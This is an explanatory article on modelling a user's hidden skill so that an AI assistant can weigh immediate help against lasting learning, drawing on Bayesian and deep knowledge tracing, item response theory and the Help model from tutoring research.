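# Modelling a user's skill as a hidden state that AI assistance changes

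## What it means to give an assistant a model of the user's skill

Intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt their teaching to each student, have for decades kept a running estimate of what the student can do alone and used it to pick the next exercise. General-purpose AI assistants, such as chatbots and coding agents, have no established equivalent of this estimate. It would let an assistant weigh the help it gives now against what the user will later be able to do without it.

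A programmer might ask an assistant every week to fix the same kind of bug, in which two parts of her program write to the same record at once and one of the changes is occasionally lost. The assistant can supply corrected code, give a hint (for example, that both functions read the record before either has written to it), or ask her what would happen if the second function started before the first had finished. Corrected code is the fastest, and in any one week it is probably what she wants. But if she gets it every week, after twenty weeks she may still be unable to fix the bug herself.

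*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar case involving a human mentor. A student keeps bringing coding problems and the mentor keeps solving them, until the mentor realises that the student is only learning to rely on help. Liu and colleagues call current AI systems short-term collaborators, because developers optimise them for instant and complete answers. Their experiments are among several in which people who had used AI then did worse without it. An assistant that answers each request in isolation cannot notice this problem as the mentor did, because it has no record of how the programmer's own ability is changing.

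### Why working code is weak evidence of skill

The programmer's *unaided competence* is how well she fixes this kind of bug without AI help. Her *assisted performance* is how well she and the assistant fix it together. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses Y for the immediate output and K for capability with the tool removed. K is measured before and after a period of use, and the change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. An assistant's logs contain plenty of data on Y but no direct measurement of K.

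How much an observer can learn from Y about the programmer's skill depends on the help she had, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the probability that she has the skill starts at 50 percent. If she pastes in a complete fix, the program works 95 percent of the time whether or not she has the skill, so a working program leaves the probability at 50 percent. If she gets only a hint, and people with the skill then succeed 90 percent of the time and people without it 40 percent, a working program raises the probability to about 69 percent. With no help, and success rates of 90 and 10 percent, it raises the probability to 90 percent, even though the code could be identical in all three cases.

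Real data support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked alone first and then with one of two language models. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted held-out answers clearly better than one with a single ability. The two abilities were correlated, at 0.64 on the highest estimate, so a good assisted score is some evidence of solo skill. But even on that estimate, solo ability left at least 38 percent of the variation in the ability to work with AI unexplained. Help also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker users by roughly 59 percent, which must make assisted scores worse at telling them apart. These participants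 were discussing quiz questions with the AI, and when a coding agent writes the whole fix, the result presumably reflects even less of the user's skill.

Output also doesn't show how the person used the help. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, distinguishes a substitute mode, in which the learner hands the practice over to the AI, from a complement mode, in which the AI explains, hints and checks while the learner keeps doing the work. Two programmers using these different modes can turn in equally good code but develop different levels of skill, and the difference appears only when they work without the tool. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an online site for programming practice and contests, and inferred AI use from patterns in their submissions. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slightly slower rating growth among most users, but showed no clear association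 among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Similar submission patterns may therefore reflect different things in different users.

An assistant could store a profile of the user, such as "experienced in Python, new to concurrent code, prefers short answers". This helps it choose the tone and level of a reply, but the profile describes the user at one date, and the assistant's own help is one thing that can make it outdated. Hints may have taught the user concurrent code, or a year of pasting fixes may have weakened a skill they once had. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) argues that delegation changes both the immediate output and the human capacity that produces future output. A fixed profile cannot record the change in capacity. Updating it from completed tasks would not solve the problem, because twenty pasted fixes would count as twenty successes.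 A single label also does not fit a whole person. Fan treats "still learning" as a property of a person in a particular domain at a particular time, so a senior engineer can be a learner with an unfamiliar library and an expert elsewhere.

### The four parts of the design

The alternative is to treat skill as a *latent state*, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that an observer has to infer from behaviour. An assistant built on this idea would repeat four steps:

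1. Observe what the user does, including what help she had while doing it.
2. Infer the latent state, that is, her current skill, from those observations.
3. Predict how each kind of help on offer would change that skill.
4. Choose the help, given the prediction and what she needs today.

The following sections take these parts in turn.

The inference produces a *learner model*, which is a system's estimate of what a person knows or can do, updated as evidence arrives. For the programmer, it might be a 35 percent probability that she can find and repair a lost update alone. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include misconceptions and emotional states. The paper argues that a large language model on its own does not maintain an explicit and accurate learner model over time, even when its replies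 seem to fit the person well.

A learner model tracks skill in separate units called *knowledge components*. LearnLab, a learning-science research centre, describes a knowledge component on its reference page *Knowledge component* as a generalisation of everyday terms like concept, principle, fact or skill, and notes that a student can have one without being able to put it into words. The weekly bug might involve one component for recognising from the symptoms that two writes have collided, another for finding where, and a third for choosing a lock that prevents it. The programmer may recognise the collision quickly but not know which lock to choose, and a single score for "concurrency" would hide that. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, warn that a wrong or overly coarse set of components produces estimates that agree with one another but still mislead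 the teaching.

The *observation model* gives the probability of each response at a given level of skill. The invented success rates above (95 percent with a pasted fix, 90 or 40 percent with a hint) were a small observation model that also accounted for the type of help. The *transition model* describes how skill changes from one task to the next. Suppose a pasted fix gives a programmer who lacks the skill a 2 percent chance of acquiring it, and a hint she works through gives her a 20 percent chance. Ignoring forgetting, the chance that she has the skill after ten weeks is 18 percent with fixes and 89 percent with hints. If each hint takes her fifteen extra minutes, she spends at most two and a half extra hours. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often she will meet the bug again and whether she will ever have to deal with it without the assistant. Choosing well when the quantity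 that matters is hidden is a standard problem in decision theory, formalised as a partially observable Markov decision process.

Nobody knows the true percentages in advance, and estimating them is much of the difficulty. The assistant also controls only the help it offers. Fan separates the assigned form of help from the share of the thinking that the person does. The programmer can skim a hint passively, or she can check a finished fix line by line. A transition model based only on which button she pressed will not capture how much of the thinking she did.

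An assistant need not choose between full help and none, and Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) object to that framing in *Proximal State Nudging*. They work on shared control, where a person and a machine steer together. Their system is meant both to help the student perform well with assistance and to improve how the student performs without it.

Few systems join the four parts, even among tutors. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutors built on large language models. Twenty modelled the learner's state explicitly, and fourteen of those used the estimate to shape what the tutor did next. Only nine also had an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome for the learner or the task. Giving a language model information about the learner does not guarantee that the information affects its replies. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Borchers and Shou took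 75 real tutoring situations, removed one piece of context at a time, and compared the replies of three models. The replies changed detectably only when the student's wrong steps were missing. The models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, are now old, but the test is still a good one for any assistant that is supposed to adapt.

There is even less evidence from outside tutoring. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, built a prototype that runs beside a coding agent and keeps a map of the concepts each developer has shown familiarity with. When a concept is missing from the map, the prototype asks the developer a question before teaching anything, because the developer may know the concept but not have shown it yet. The user studies have not yet been run. For now, the case for the full design rests on theory and on results from tutors, laboratory tasks and simulations,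 and applying these to an everyday assistant is an inference.

### What a tutor has that an assistant lacks

Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that many American schools use to teach mathematics, show what information a learner model has in the setting it was designed for. In *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, Koedinger and Aleven explain that each unit of the curriculum has a set of target knowledge components, each covering roughly what a student needs for one step of a problem. When the student enters a step, the tutor marks it, and a statistical model updates its estimate of the student's mastery of that component. The tutor keeps selecting problems until the student has mastered the whole set. A student who is stuck can ask for hints, the last of which gives the answer. If the student reaches that last hint, the tutor brings the same component back later so that the student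 can show mastery without assistance. A teacher is also in the room and spends about 60 percent of the course time leading other activities.

The programmer's assistant has no syllabus and works on whatever broken code the programmer brings. A bug may have many acceptable fixes, and the assistant often gets no reliable sign of whether the one she used kept working. It cannot schedule a second attempt, since the next one comes when the code fails again, and by then she may have switched to another tool.

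The purpose also differs, since a student takes a lesson to learn, while a programmer uses an assistant to get a program running. Fan cites usage figures from one major assistant platform, where the most common way of using the assistant, at 32.6 percent, was to delegate a task and take the output. Coursework accounted for about one conversation in eight. A student expects a tutor to withhold an answer now and then, but a programmer with a deadline would reasonably call that a defect. An assistant has the advantage of access to real work, possibly for months, while a tutor sees only exercises. But that work is ungraded, and much of it already includes the assistant's own contribution.

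### The assistance dilemma

Designers of tutors faced this trade-off long before chatbots. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named it the *assistance dilemma*, the question of when instruction should give students information and when it should withhold it. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, low assistance makes students construct knowledge for themselves but may leave them frustrated and wasting time. High assistance gives them what they would not have found alone, but it may reduce their engagement or keep lasting memories from forming. Koedinger and Aleven thought the best level depended on the goal of the instruction and on what the student already knew relative to that goal. If they are right, no single level of assistance can suit every user, and a system needs some estimate of what a user knows before it can choose one.

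*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies that fit this view. In a chemistry tutor, an intermediate level of help led to better learning than either worked examples or unaided problem solving. In a programming tutor, students learned most when hints brought their predicted chance of success to about 50 percent. In Maniktala and colleagues' own logic tutor, unsolicited hints improved the later test results of students who started with little knowledge. Among students who started with more knowledge, heavier hint use tended to go with worse results, though that correlation was not statistically significant.

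Letting students decide when to get help does not solve the problem, because some ask for hints just to finish sooner and others avoid asking when they need to. Maniktala and colleagues add that the problem is harder in open-ended tasks, where many different solutions can be correct and a system cannot easily tell whether a student is lost or taking an unusual route. Their logic proofs have a definite goal and fixed rules, but much of the work people bring to an assistant has neither. The result of that work also matters in its own right, since an unfixed bug can lose a customer's data rather than just some of a student's time, as an unfinished exercise does.

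Writers on AI risk worry about the same trade-off across a whole society. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern about enfeeblement, the danger that people gradually lose the know-how to maintain their civilisation as AI systems take over the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces that loss to many small decisions to delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises a more immediate worry, that people will remain accountable for outcomes after they have lost the hands-on experience needed to resolve a critical failure.

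## Bayesian and deep knowledge tracing

Inferring a hidden skill from a person's answers has the longest history of the four parts of the design. Researchers on tutoring systems use the term *knowledge tracing* for estimating a learner's changing skill from a sequence of responses. Bayesian knowledge tracing, introduced in the early 1990s, keeps one probability for each skill and updates it after every answer with simple arithmetic. Deep knowledge tracing, introduced in 2015, trains a neural network to predict the student's next answer and treats the numbers inside the network as a record of what the student knows.

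An assistant could draw on either of these tutoring models, but it would have to modify the standard Bayesian one, because in that model a person who has learned a skill can never lose it.

### A skill as a hidden switch

Albert Corbett and John Anderson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, designed the Bayesian model for a tutor that taught students to write short programs. Later researchers usually cite their 1994–95 account, but *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) had already described the method. In an early exercise, students had to write an expression in the programming language Lisp that returns c from the list (c d e). The tutor contained several hundred rules for writing such programs, each in effect a knowledge component, and kept a probability that the student had learned each one.

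The model treats a rule as either unlearned or learned. This state is hidden, and the tutor records only whether the student gets a step right. That is an unreliable sign, since a student who knows the rule may still make a mistake and one who doesn't may guess correctly. The model is therefore a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden state changes from one step to the next with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

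Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, list the four numbers that the model needs for each rule:

- *Initial knowledge*, L₀: the probability that the student knows the rule before first using it in the tutor.
- *Learn*, T: the probability that a student who lacks the rule acquires it at one opportunity to use it.
- *Guess*, G: the probability of a right answer from a student who lacks the rule.
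- *Slip*, S: the probability of a wrong answer from a student who knows it.

Guess and slip form the observation model. The transition model is a single number, T, which stays the same regardless of whether the student answered correctly or what help they had. The developers estimate all four numbers in advance from earlier students' records, so the tutor can start tracing a new student immediately.

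### The update, with numbers

Let L be the current probability that the student knows the rule. After a right answer, Bayes' theorem gives a revised probability L′:

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The numerator is the probability that the student knows the rule and answers correctly. The denominator adds the probability of a lucky guess, which makes it the total probability of a right answer. After a wrong answer the formula becomes:

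L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The student may also have learned the rule during the attempt, so a learning step follows in both cases:

L(next) = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose the programmer with the lost updates tries to find such bugs on her own, and take invented values of 0.30 for initial knowledge, 0.15 for learn, 0.20 for guess and 0.10 for slip. Her first answer is right. The probability that she knew how and succeeded is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability that she guessed is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The revised probability is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. The learning step adds 15 percent of the remaining 0.34 and brings the estimate to 0.71. Three responses run as follows:

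| Her answer | Estimate before | After the evidence | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Wrong | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Right | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The mistake greatly lowers the estimate of her skill, because with these values people who lack the skill fail eight times as often as people who have it. The order of the answers also affects the estimate. With the same score of two out of three, it would have ended at 0.89 if the mistake had come first and at 0.68 if it had come last. An early failure followed by successes suggests learning, which the model can represent.

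The estimate also gives the probability that she will get the next bug right, L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, which is 73 percent after these three answers. Most tests of these models compare such predictions with what students actually do.

### What a probability of 0.95 means

Corbett and Anderson's tutor kept assigning exercises until every rule in a section had reached a probability of at least 0.95, and many tutors have used the same threshold since. In the example, two more right answers would raise the programmer's probability to 0.94 and then to 0.99, past the threshold.

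In a two-state model, 0.95 is the estimated probability that the learner knows the rule, not the share of the rule the learner knows. *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* argues more broadly that the usual criteria combine how much a learner knows with how uncertain the estimate is, and proposes a model that separates them. A programmer who always repairs simple lost updates but repairs difficult ones only half the time doesn't fit either state. The designer can split the skill into two components, but must know where to split it.

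Corbett and colleagues report results for 25 students who went through five sections of the Lisp course, doing 38 required problems and then, on average, 29 more until the model's estimate for every rule reached the 0.95 threshold. On the tests, 56 percent of them reached the level of an A, or 90 percent correct, compared with 24 percent of the 21 students who did only the required problems. The additional practice could by itself explain much of the difference, but the tutor did direct it to the rules that each student seemed to lack.

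The model also consistently overestimated students' scores. It predicted 94, 89 and 86 percent correct on three tests, but the students scored 88, 81 and 81 percent. In follow-up studies, students who fell short had worked longer on the test than the others, so a loss of motivation was unlikely to be the cause. The time since a topic came up made no difference, which was evidence against forgetting. Corbett and colleagues concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, a student might choose whichever operator the tutor's on-screen skill meter had not yet ticked off. The model overestimated students more when they had less factual knowledge of Lisp, with a correlation of −0.63.

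That finding matters for AI assistance because the tutor graded every step, controlled the exercises and recorded requests for help, yet its interface still gave away enough to inflate the estimate of unaided competence. An assistant that writes part of the answer would presumably inflate it much more. Corbett and colleagues also mention that high-school students at neighbouring computers helped one another. Such help can be good teaching, but it makes the tracing less valid because the model treats every answer as the student's own.

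Later evidence on the threshold comes from Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in several African countries use over WhatsApp. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues followed 543 students from one short lesson to the next. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of 0.98 or more answered 83 percent of the next lesson's questions correctly, against 69 percent for those between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap shrank to about 4 percentage points once the analysis allowed for differences between students and problems. Nobody assigned the students to different thresholds, so the remaining gap could partly reflect which students reach 0.98. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A tutor that stops too early wastes part of the next lesson, while an assistant that wrongly treats someone as competent might leave a faulty repair in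 a running system.

### A model without forgetting

In the standard model, a rule can move from unlearned to learned but never back. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) explain in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* that researchers typically use the model for practice over brief intervals. Assuming that learners never forget does little harm over an afternoon of Lisp exercises, but it is a problem over several years of working with an assistant, because it rules out *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of use, whatever the data are.

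Khajah and colleagues write that once the model infers that a student has learned a skill, even a long run of failures cannot change the inference. The estimate can still fall, but it falls late and for the wrong reason. With the values used above, suppose the programmer finds the bug alone ten times in a row, which takes the estimate beyond 0.999999. She then lets the assistant handle such bugs for a year, and afterwards fails six times in a row on her own. The estimate is still 0.99. It drops below one half only at the ninth failure, and under the model's assumptions that drop can only mean that she never had the skill and guessed correctly ten times. The year of relying on the assistant has no effect on the estimate, because the model updates it only when an attempt is recorded.

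The defect can be fixed in principle by adding a fifth parameter, F, the probability of losing the skill between one opportunity and the next. The last step then becomes L(next) = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T. With F at 0.05, two failures after the same ten successes bring the estimate down to 0.31. But with these values the estimate can never rise above 0.94, so a tutor with the usual threshold would never let anyone move on. How quickly real skills fade, and whether the cause is disuse or the passage of time, must be determined empirically.

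### Ability as a continuous quantity

Item response theory, a statistical framework that psychologists developed for tests, replaces the switch with a scale. Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning meets Assessment*, trace it to work by Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and by Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and others in the 1950s and 1960s. In its simplest form each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer is a logistic function of the difference:

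P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance is 73 percent if their ability is one point higher and 27 percent if it is one point lower. Fuller versions add a number for how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people, along with a floor for guessing and a ceiling for careless errors, which play the same role as guess and slip. The model can describe the programmer who repairs simple bugs reliably and hard ones half the time by giving her a single ability and each bug its own difficulty.

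The original theory treats ability as fixed, which suits an examination but not a year of work. Dynamic versions let it change. In a simple one that Deonovic and colleagues describe, ability at each step equals ability at the previous step plus a random amount. That amount can be negative, so the model can represent decline. It doesn't explain the decline, because the random amount doesn't depend on whether the user spent the month practising or pasting in fixes.

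Deonovic and colleagues also show how the two approaches connect. In Bayesian tracing with forgetting, if a learner practises indefinitely, the probability of being in the learned state settles at T / (T + F), where T is the probability of learning and F the probability of forgetting. With T at 0.15 and F at 0.05, this is 75 percent. Writing θ for the logarithm of T and b for the logarithm of F turns the fraction into the logistic formula above. The match is partly formal, since both numbers here belong to the skill, whereas in a test θ belongs to the person and b to the question. It also requires some forgetting, because with F at zero the long-run probability is 100 percent for anyone with any chance of learning.

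Deonovic and colleagues' main criticism is that neither model represents teaching. They compare Bayesian tracing to a cannon, whose initial settings almost entirely determine the path of the shot, and contrast it with an aeroplane that a pilot can steer. An assistant that chooses among a fix, a hint and a question needs a model in which the probability of learning depends on the help given.

### How deep knowledge tracing works

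In *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Piech, Spencer and colleagues (2015) replaced the known-or-unknown skill state and four parameters of Bayesian knowledge tracing with a recurrent neural network trained on students' answers. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next.

With M exercises, each response is encoded as a list of 2M numbers, all 0 except for a single 1. *Back to the Basics* (2016) describes a layout that uses the first half of the list for right answers and the second half for wrong ones. With three exercises, a right answer to exercise 2 puts the 1 in position 2, and a wrong answer puts it in position 5. When there are too many exercises for this, Piech and colleagues instead give each combination of exercise and result a shorter list of random numbers.

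*Updating the hidden state.* The network combines the encoded response x with its previous hidden state h, a list of 200 numbers in their experiments:

h(t) = tanh(W₁x(t) + W₂h(t−1) + c₁)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, c₁ is a list of constants, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Piech and colleagues obtained their main results with a more complex version, a long short-term memory network, which can keep a value for many steps until something in the input clears it.

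*Predicting every exercise.* A further table of weights turns the hidden state into M probabilities:

y(t) = σ(W₃h(t) + c₂)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in item response theory, and each entry of y(t) is the predicted chance that the student would get one particular exercise right if it came next.

The student then attempts one exercise, and training compares the entry for that exercise with the actual result. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that result. A prediction of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22 if the student succeeds and 1.61 if the student fails. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over all students and steps.

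The penalty depends only on how accurately the network predicts the next answer, so the hidden state may carry anything that improves prediction, including how attentive the student has been in the last few minutes, as well as skill. The advantage is that developers need no theory of the subject. On exercises from Khan Academy, an online learning site, the network updated its predictions for finding intercepts, graphing lines and other tasks after each of one student's 50 answers. Piech and colleagues also used trained networks to plan practice by computing how each available exercise would change a student's predicted success. This is close to the third part of an assistant's design, predicting the effect of an action, but the only actions were exercises and the training data contained no record of help.

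### The dispute over accuracy

Piech and colleagues reported that their network scored an AUC of 0.86 on a standard set of answers from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, which was 25 percent higher than the best earlier model's 0.69. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

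A year later Khajah and colleagues recalculated the comparison and found much of the gap elsewhere. Plain Bayesian tracing scored 0.73 in their hands rather than the 0.67 that Piech and colleagues had given for it, apparently because the original comparison had computed the measure in different ways for the two models. That accounted for roughly a third of the difference between 0.67 and 0.86. Adding forgetting removed about another half. Khajah and colleagues also gave the Bayesian model an overall ability for each student and a procedure for regrouping exercises into skills, and tested the full version on four sets of data:

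| Data | Plain Bayesian tracing, as Piech and colleagues reported it | Plain Bayesian tracing, as Khajah and colleagues recalculated it | Extended Bayesian tracing | Deep tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments mathematics | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 or 0.82 |
| University engineering | – | – | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish | – | – | 0.85 | 0.84 |

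The papers give different figures for deep tracing on simulated students. Khajah and colleagues report 0.75, which puts their own model ahead, but a version of *Deep Knowledge Tracing* lists 0.82, which would put their model slightly behind. With either figure, the two approaches performed similarly on average. In the same year, *Back to the Basics* drew the broader conclusion that Bayesian extensions of item response theory outperformed neural networks.

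The large improvement from adding forgetting does not necessarily mean that the ASSISTments students lost skill between exercises. Khajah and colleagues point out that a distracted student is likely to fail several problems in a row, and that a forgetting probability lets the model give more weight to recent answers. On the same data, a simple average in which the weight of an old answer halves about every five exercises predicted better than standard Bayesian tracing. A fitted value of F can therefore measure attention as much as memory. Anyone who used a value fitted to a tutor's logs as a rate of deskilling would probably be wrong, perhaps by a wide margin.

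Their other extensions show what else the plain model leaves out. On the ASSISTments data, a student's accuracy on earlier skills correlated at 0.39 with accuracy on the next skill. Plain Bayesian tracing ignores this correlation because it estimates each skill using only the student's answers on that skill.

### What the network's hidden state means

Khajah and colleagues calculated that for 50 skills, a network like Piech and colleagues' has about 250,000 adjustable weights, compared with 200 numbers for the Bayesian model, which is only part of why the network is hard to interpret. Each of its predictions has the form σ(w·h + c), where w is a list of weights for one exercise. Item response theory with several abilities per person uses the same formula, with h as the person's abilities and w as how much the exercise draws on each. Vie and Kashima (2023) make this connection in the title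 of *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, and show on several data sets that a simpler final stage than the original can predict better.

The prediction formula alone doesn't determine which ability each entry of the hidden state represents. If the state had only two entries, we could replace them with their sum and their difference and adjust the weights in w to compensate, without changing any prediction. The first entry might represent "recognises a lost update" and the second "knows which lock to use", or each might mix the two. In Bayesian tracing, the designer sets the meaning by deciding beforehand which exercises count as evidence for which skill.

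One way around the problem is to ignore the hidden state and use the predictions. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) estimates a student's skill by averaging the predicted probability of success on every item the student answered within that skill. It then tests such estimates against what students do outside the system, which is a better test for present purposes than predicting the next answer inside it. The networks' predicted chance of success sometimes fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one, and the paper's implementation includes a correction for this. A designer would have trouble justifying a withheld answer to a user with an estimate that falls when the user succeeds.

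### Neural tracing in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to keep the network's accuracy while giving the learner's state an explicit meaning. Many models now use attention instead of recurrence, which weights past answers differently, and some researchers have offered these weights as an explanation of the predictions. *AlignKT* (2025) objects that the weights show which earlier answers were relevant, but not how well the student has mastered each skill. Its model instead produces an explicit value for every skill. In one example, right answers on one concept also raised the value for a similar concept. Less evidence is needed if the two concepts really are similar, but the increase creates false confidence if they aren't.

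*RegKT* (2026) uses item response theory to link each hidden state to a single proficiency value. Its estimates came close to a reference value for students outside the training data. *DIKT* (2026) gives each skill a value between fixed limits. One number per skill is still a narrow description of a person, and *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) notes that some interpretable methods still rely on such estimates. We can't tell from a value of 0.4 for locks whether the programmer has never used one or believes that a lock on one function also protects another.

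A readable state now seems possible with little loss of accuracy. In *UNVaMP*, Cook, Zerouali and colleagues built two versions of a network that differ in the last stage. The opaque version predicts answers through a further neural network, and the readable one through item response theory, with a proficiency for each skill. The opaque version predicted best among the models they compared on three of four data sets, with the readable one only slightly behind. Both give the uncertainty of each estimate, and training penalises sudden jumps from one estimate to the next. The network also accepts other inputs, such as the time since the last attempt. An assistant would need to add the kind of help given, though this alone would not separate the help's immediate effect from its lasting one.

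Some researchers have added neural methods to Bayesian tracing. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation*, use a network to find extra skill labels for exercises and give these to a Bayesian model with forgetting. With the extra labels, the Bayesian model beat the original deep model on some benchmarks. They also warn that the original implementation of deep tracing is prone to leakage, where information about the answer reaches the model before it makes its prediction, so old scores need to be interpreted carefully. Khajah, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, rewrote Bayesian tracing to run on the same software as neural networks and extended it to learn skill labels and several abilities per student. On seven of eight data sets, it came within 0.04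 AUC of the best models. Cook and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, a logistic regression with automatically selected features, which recently outperformed several deep models on four benchmarks.

Neural models often predict best, but their margin depends on the data, and well-built simple models keep catching up. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing*, observe that researchers mostly judge an estimate of knowledge by how well it predicts students' answers. That test is too narrow for an AI assistant, because a network could predict the assisted results in the assistant's logs very accurately and still reveal almost nothing about what the user can do alone.

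### Choosing between them for an assistant

The Bayesian model is clearly easier to interpret than the newer neural models. Zhang and colleagues report that tutoring systems, including Rori, still use it widely because teachers can use its estimates, even though newer models predict better. An AI assistant also needs estimates it can explain, since users might reasonably ask why it thinks they can't fix a bug. Each change in a Bayesian estimate follows from one answer and four or five numbers. Khajah adds that the model can use later answers to revise earlier estimates. If the programmer fails alone in June, the same equations can lower the estimate of what she knew in May. This would help when the record is mostly assisted work with only an occasional *unaided check*, a task she does without help. The newer neural models can also produce a readable state, but people usually can't trace how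 the evidence led to it.

Both kinds of model learn their settings from many people and then follow a new person from the first answer, so having little data per user need not rule out a neural network. The difficulty is getting suitable data from many people. Piech and colleagues had half a million ASSISTments answers from about 16,000 students, with 124 recurring exercise labels. The programmer's bugs come without labels, so a person or program would first have to decide which skills each bug involved and whether she had succeeded.

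Given such labels, a Bayesian model with four numbers per skill needs far fewer examples than a network with 250,000 weights. It can also start from an estimate based on the user's other skills, as the correlation of 0.39 suggests. However, Deonovic and colleagues note that the data cannot determine even these four numbers uniquely without added constraints, especially when the model includes forgetting. Conversations also supply much poorer data than exercises.

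Plain Bayesian tracing is weakest when skills overlap. Corbett and Anderson's tutor could link each step to a particular rule because its designers had written both, but repairing a lost update may require three skills together. If the programmer has each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, she succeeds about half the time. Leaving out guesses and slips, a failure then lowers each probability from 0.80 to 0.59, but doesn't show which skill was missing. The plain model cannot make this calculation because it treats every skill separately. Dynamic Bayesian models can, and Liu, Shen and colleagues' survey describes a version in which designers specify which skills are prerequisites for others. Neural models can learn such links without having them specified, if there are enough data.

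A reasonable design for an assistant would probably combine the two approaches. It would keep an explicit probability or ability for each skill, with forgetting and a measure of uncertainty, and use a neural network to propose which skills a piece of work involved and how skills are related. *UNVaMP* and Badran and Preisach's research show that parts of this design work on tutoring data. But neither those models nor the older ones in their standard form can distinguish a hint that taught the programmer something from a hint that only got her program running.

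## Separating help's immediate effect from its lasting effect

The standard models in tutoring systems use only a student's first attempt at a question and mark it wrong if the student asked for a hint, as Wang and Heffernan (2011) explain in *The "Assistance" Model*. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a data set for testing how well language models trace knowledge, still applies this rule, scoring the answer 0 when a student reveals the solution and then enters it correctly.

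Counting a help request as a wrong answer does little harm in a tutoring system, because students attempt many steps alone and usually ask for a hint when they are stuck. But people who use a general-purpose assistant get help with nearly every task, often to save time on things they could do themselves. Suppose the programmer is an expert, with a 95 percent estimated chance of knowing how to repair a lost update, and she hands three such bugs to the assistant during a busy week. With the values used for her in the previous section, the estimate falls to 21 percent. After further requests it settles at about 17 percent, where a beginner's estimate would also end up.

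Counting assisted successes as ordinary successes causes the opposite error. In *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance*, Maniktala, Chi and Barnes (2022) describe a logic tutor that predicted at each step whether a student would need help. It classed quick, efficient steps as expert-like. Students who followed its hints produced such steps, and the tutor too often predicted that they needed no more help. The researchers suspected that the hints were causing these errors, so they added hint use to the predictor's inputs. The predictions improved, and students who received help based on them finished training about 20 percent faster than students who got no unsolicited hints, and did better on a later test.

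An assistant could also leave assisted tasks out of the record, but it would then have hardly any data and would miss whatever the programmer learned or failed to practise during those tasks.

### The Help model

In *Does Help Help?*, Chang, Beck and colleagues (2006) added a variable to Bayesian knowledge tracing that records whether the student received help just before an attempt. Their Help model links this variable to performance, to represent the *scaffolding effect* (the boost that help gives on the current task only), and to knowledge, to represent the *teaching effect* (the lasting change in skill). Earlier models had assumed either that help did not affect learning or that it did not affect immediate performance.

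The model gives each of the four parameters in Bayesian knowledge tracing two values, one for attempts with help and one for attempts without. Help's immediate effect, scaffolding, appears as a higher probability of a lucky guess or a lower probability of a slip. Its lasting effect, teaching, appears as a higher probability of learning.

The data came from the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud and uses speech recognition to accept or reject each word. Over the 2002–03 school year, 360 children aged six to eight read about 1.95 million words with it. Chang and colleagues treated every English word as a separate skill and obtained these average values:

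| Model | Initial knowledge | Learn | Guess | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.618 | 0.077 | 0.689 | 0.056 |
| Help model, without help | 0.660 | 0.083 | 0.655 | 0.058 |
| Help model, with help | 0.278 | 0.088 | 0.944 | 0.009 |

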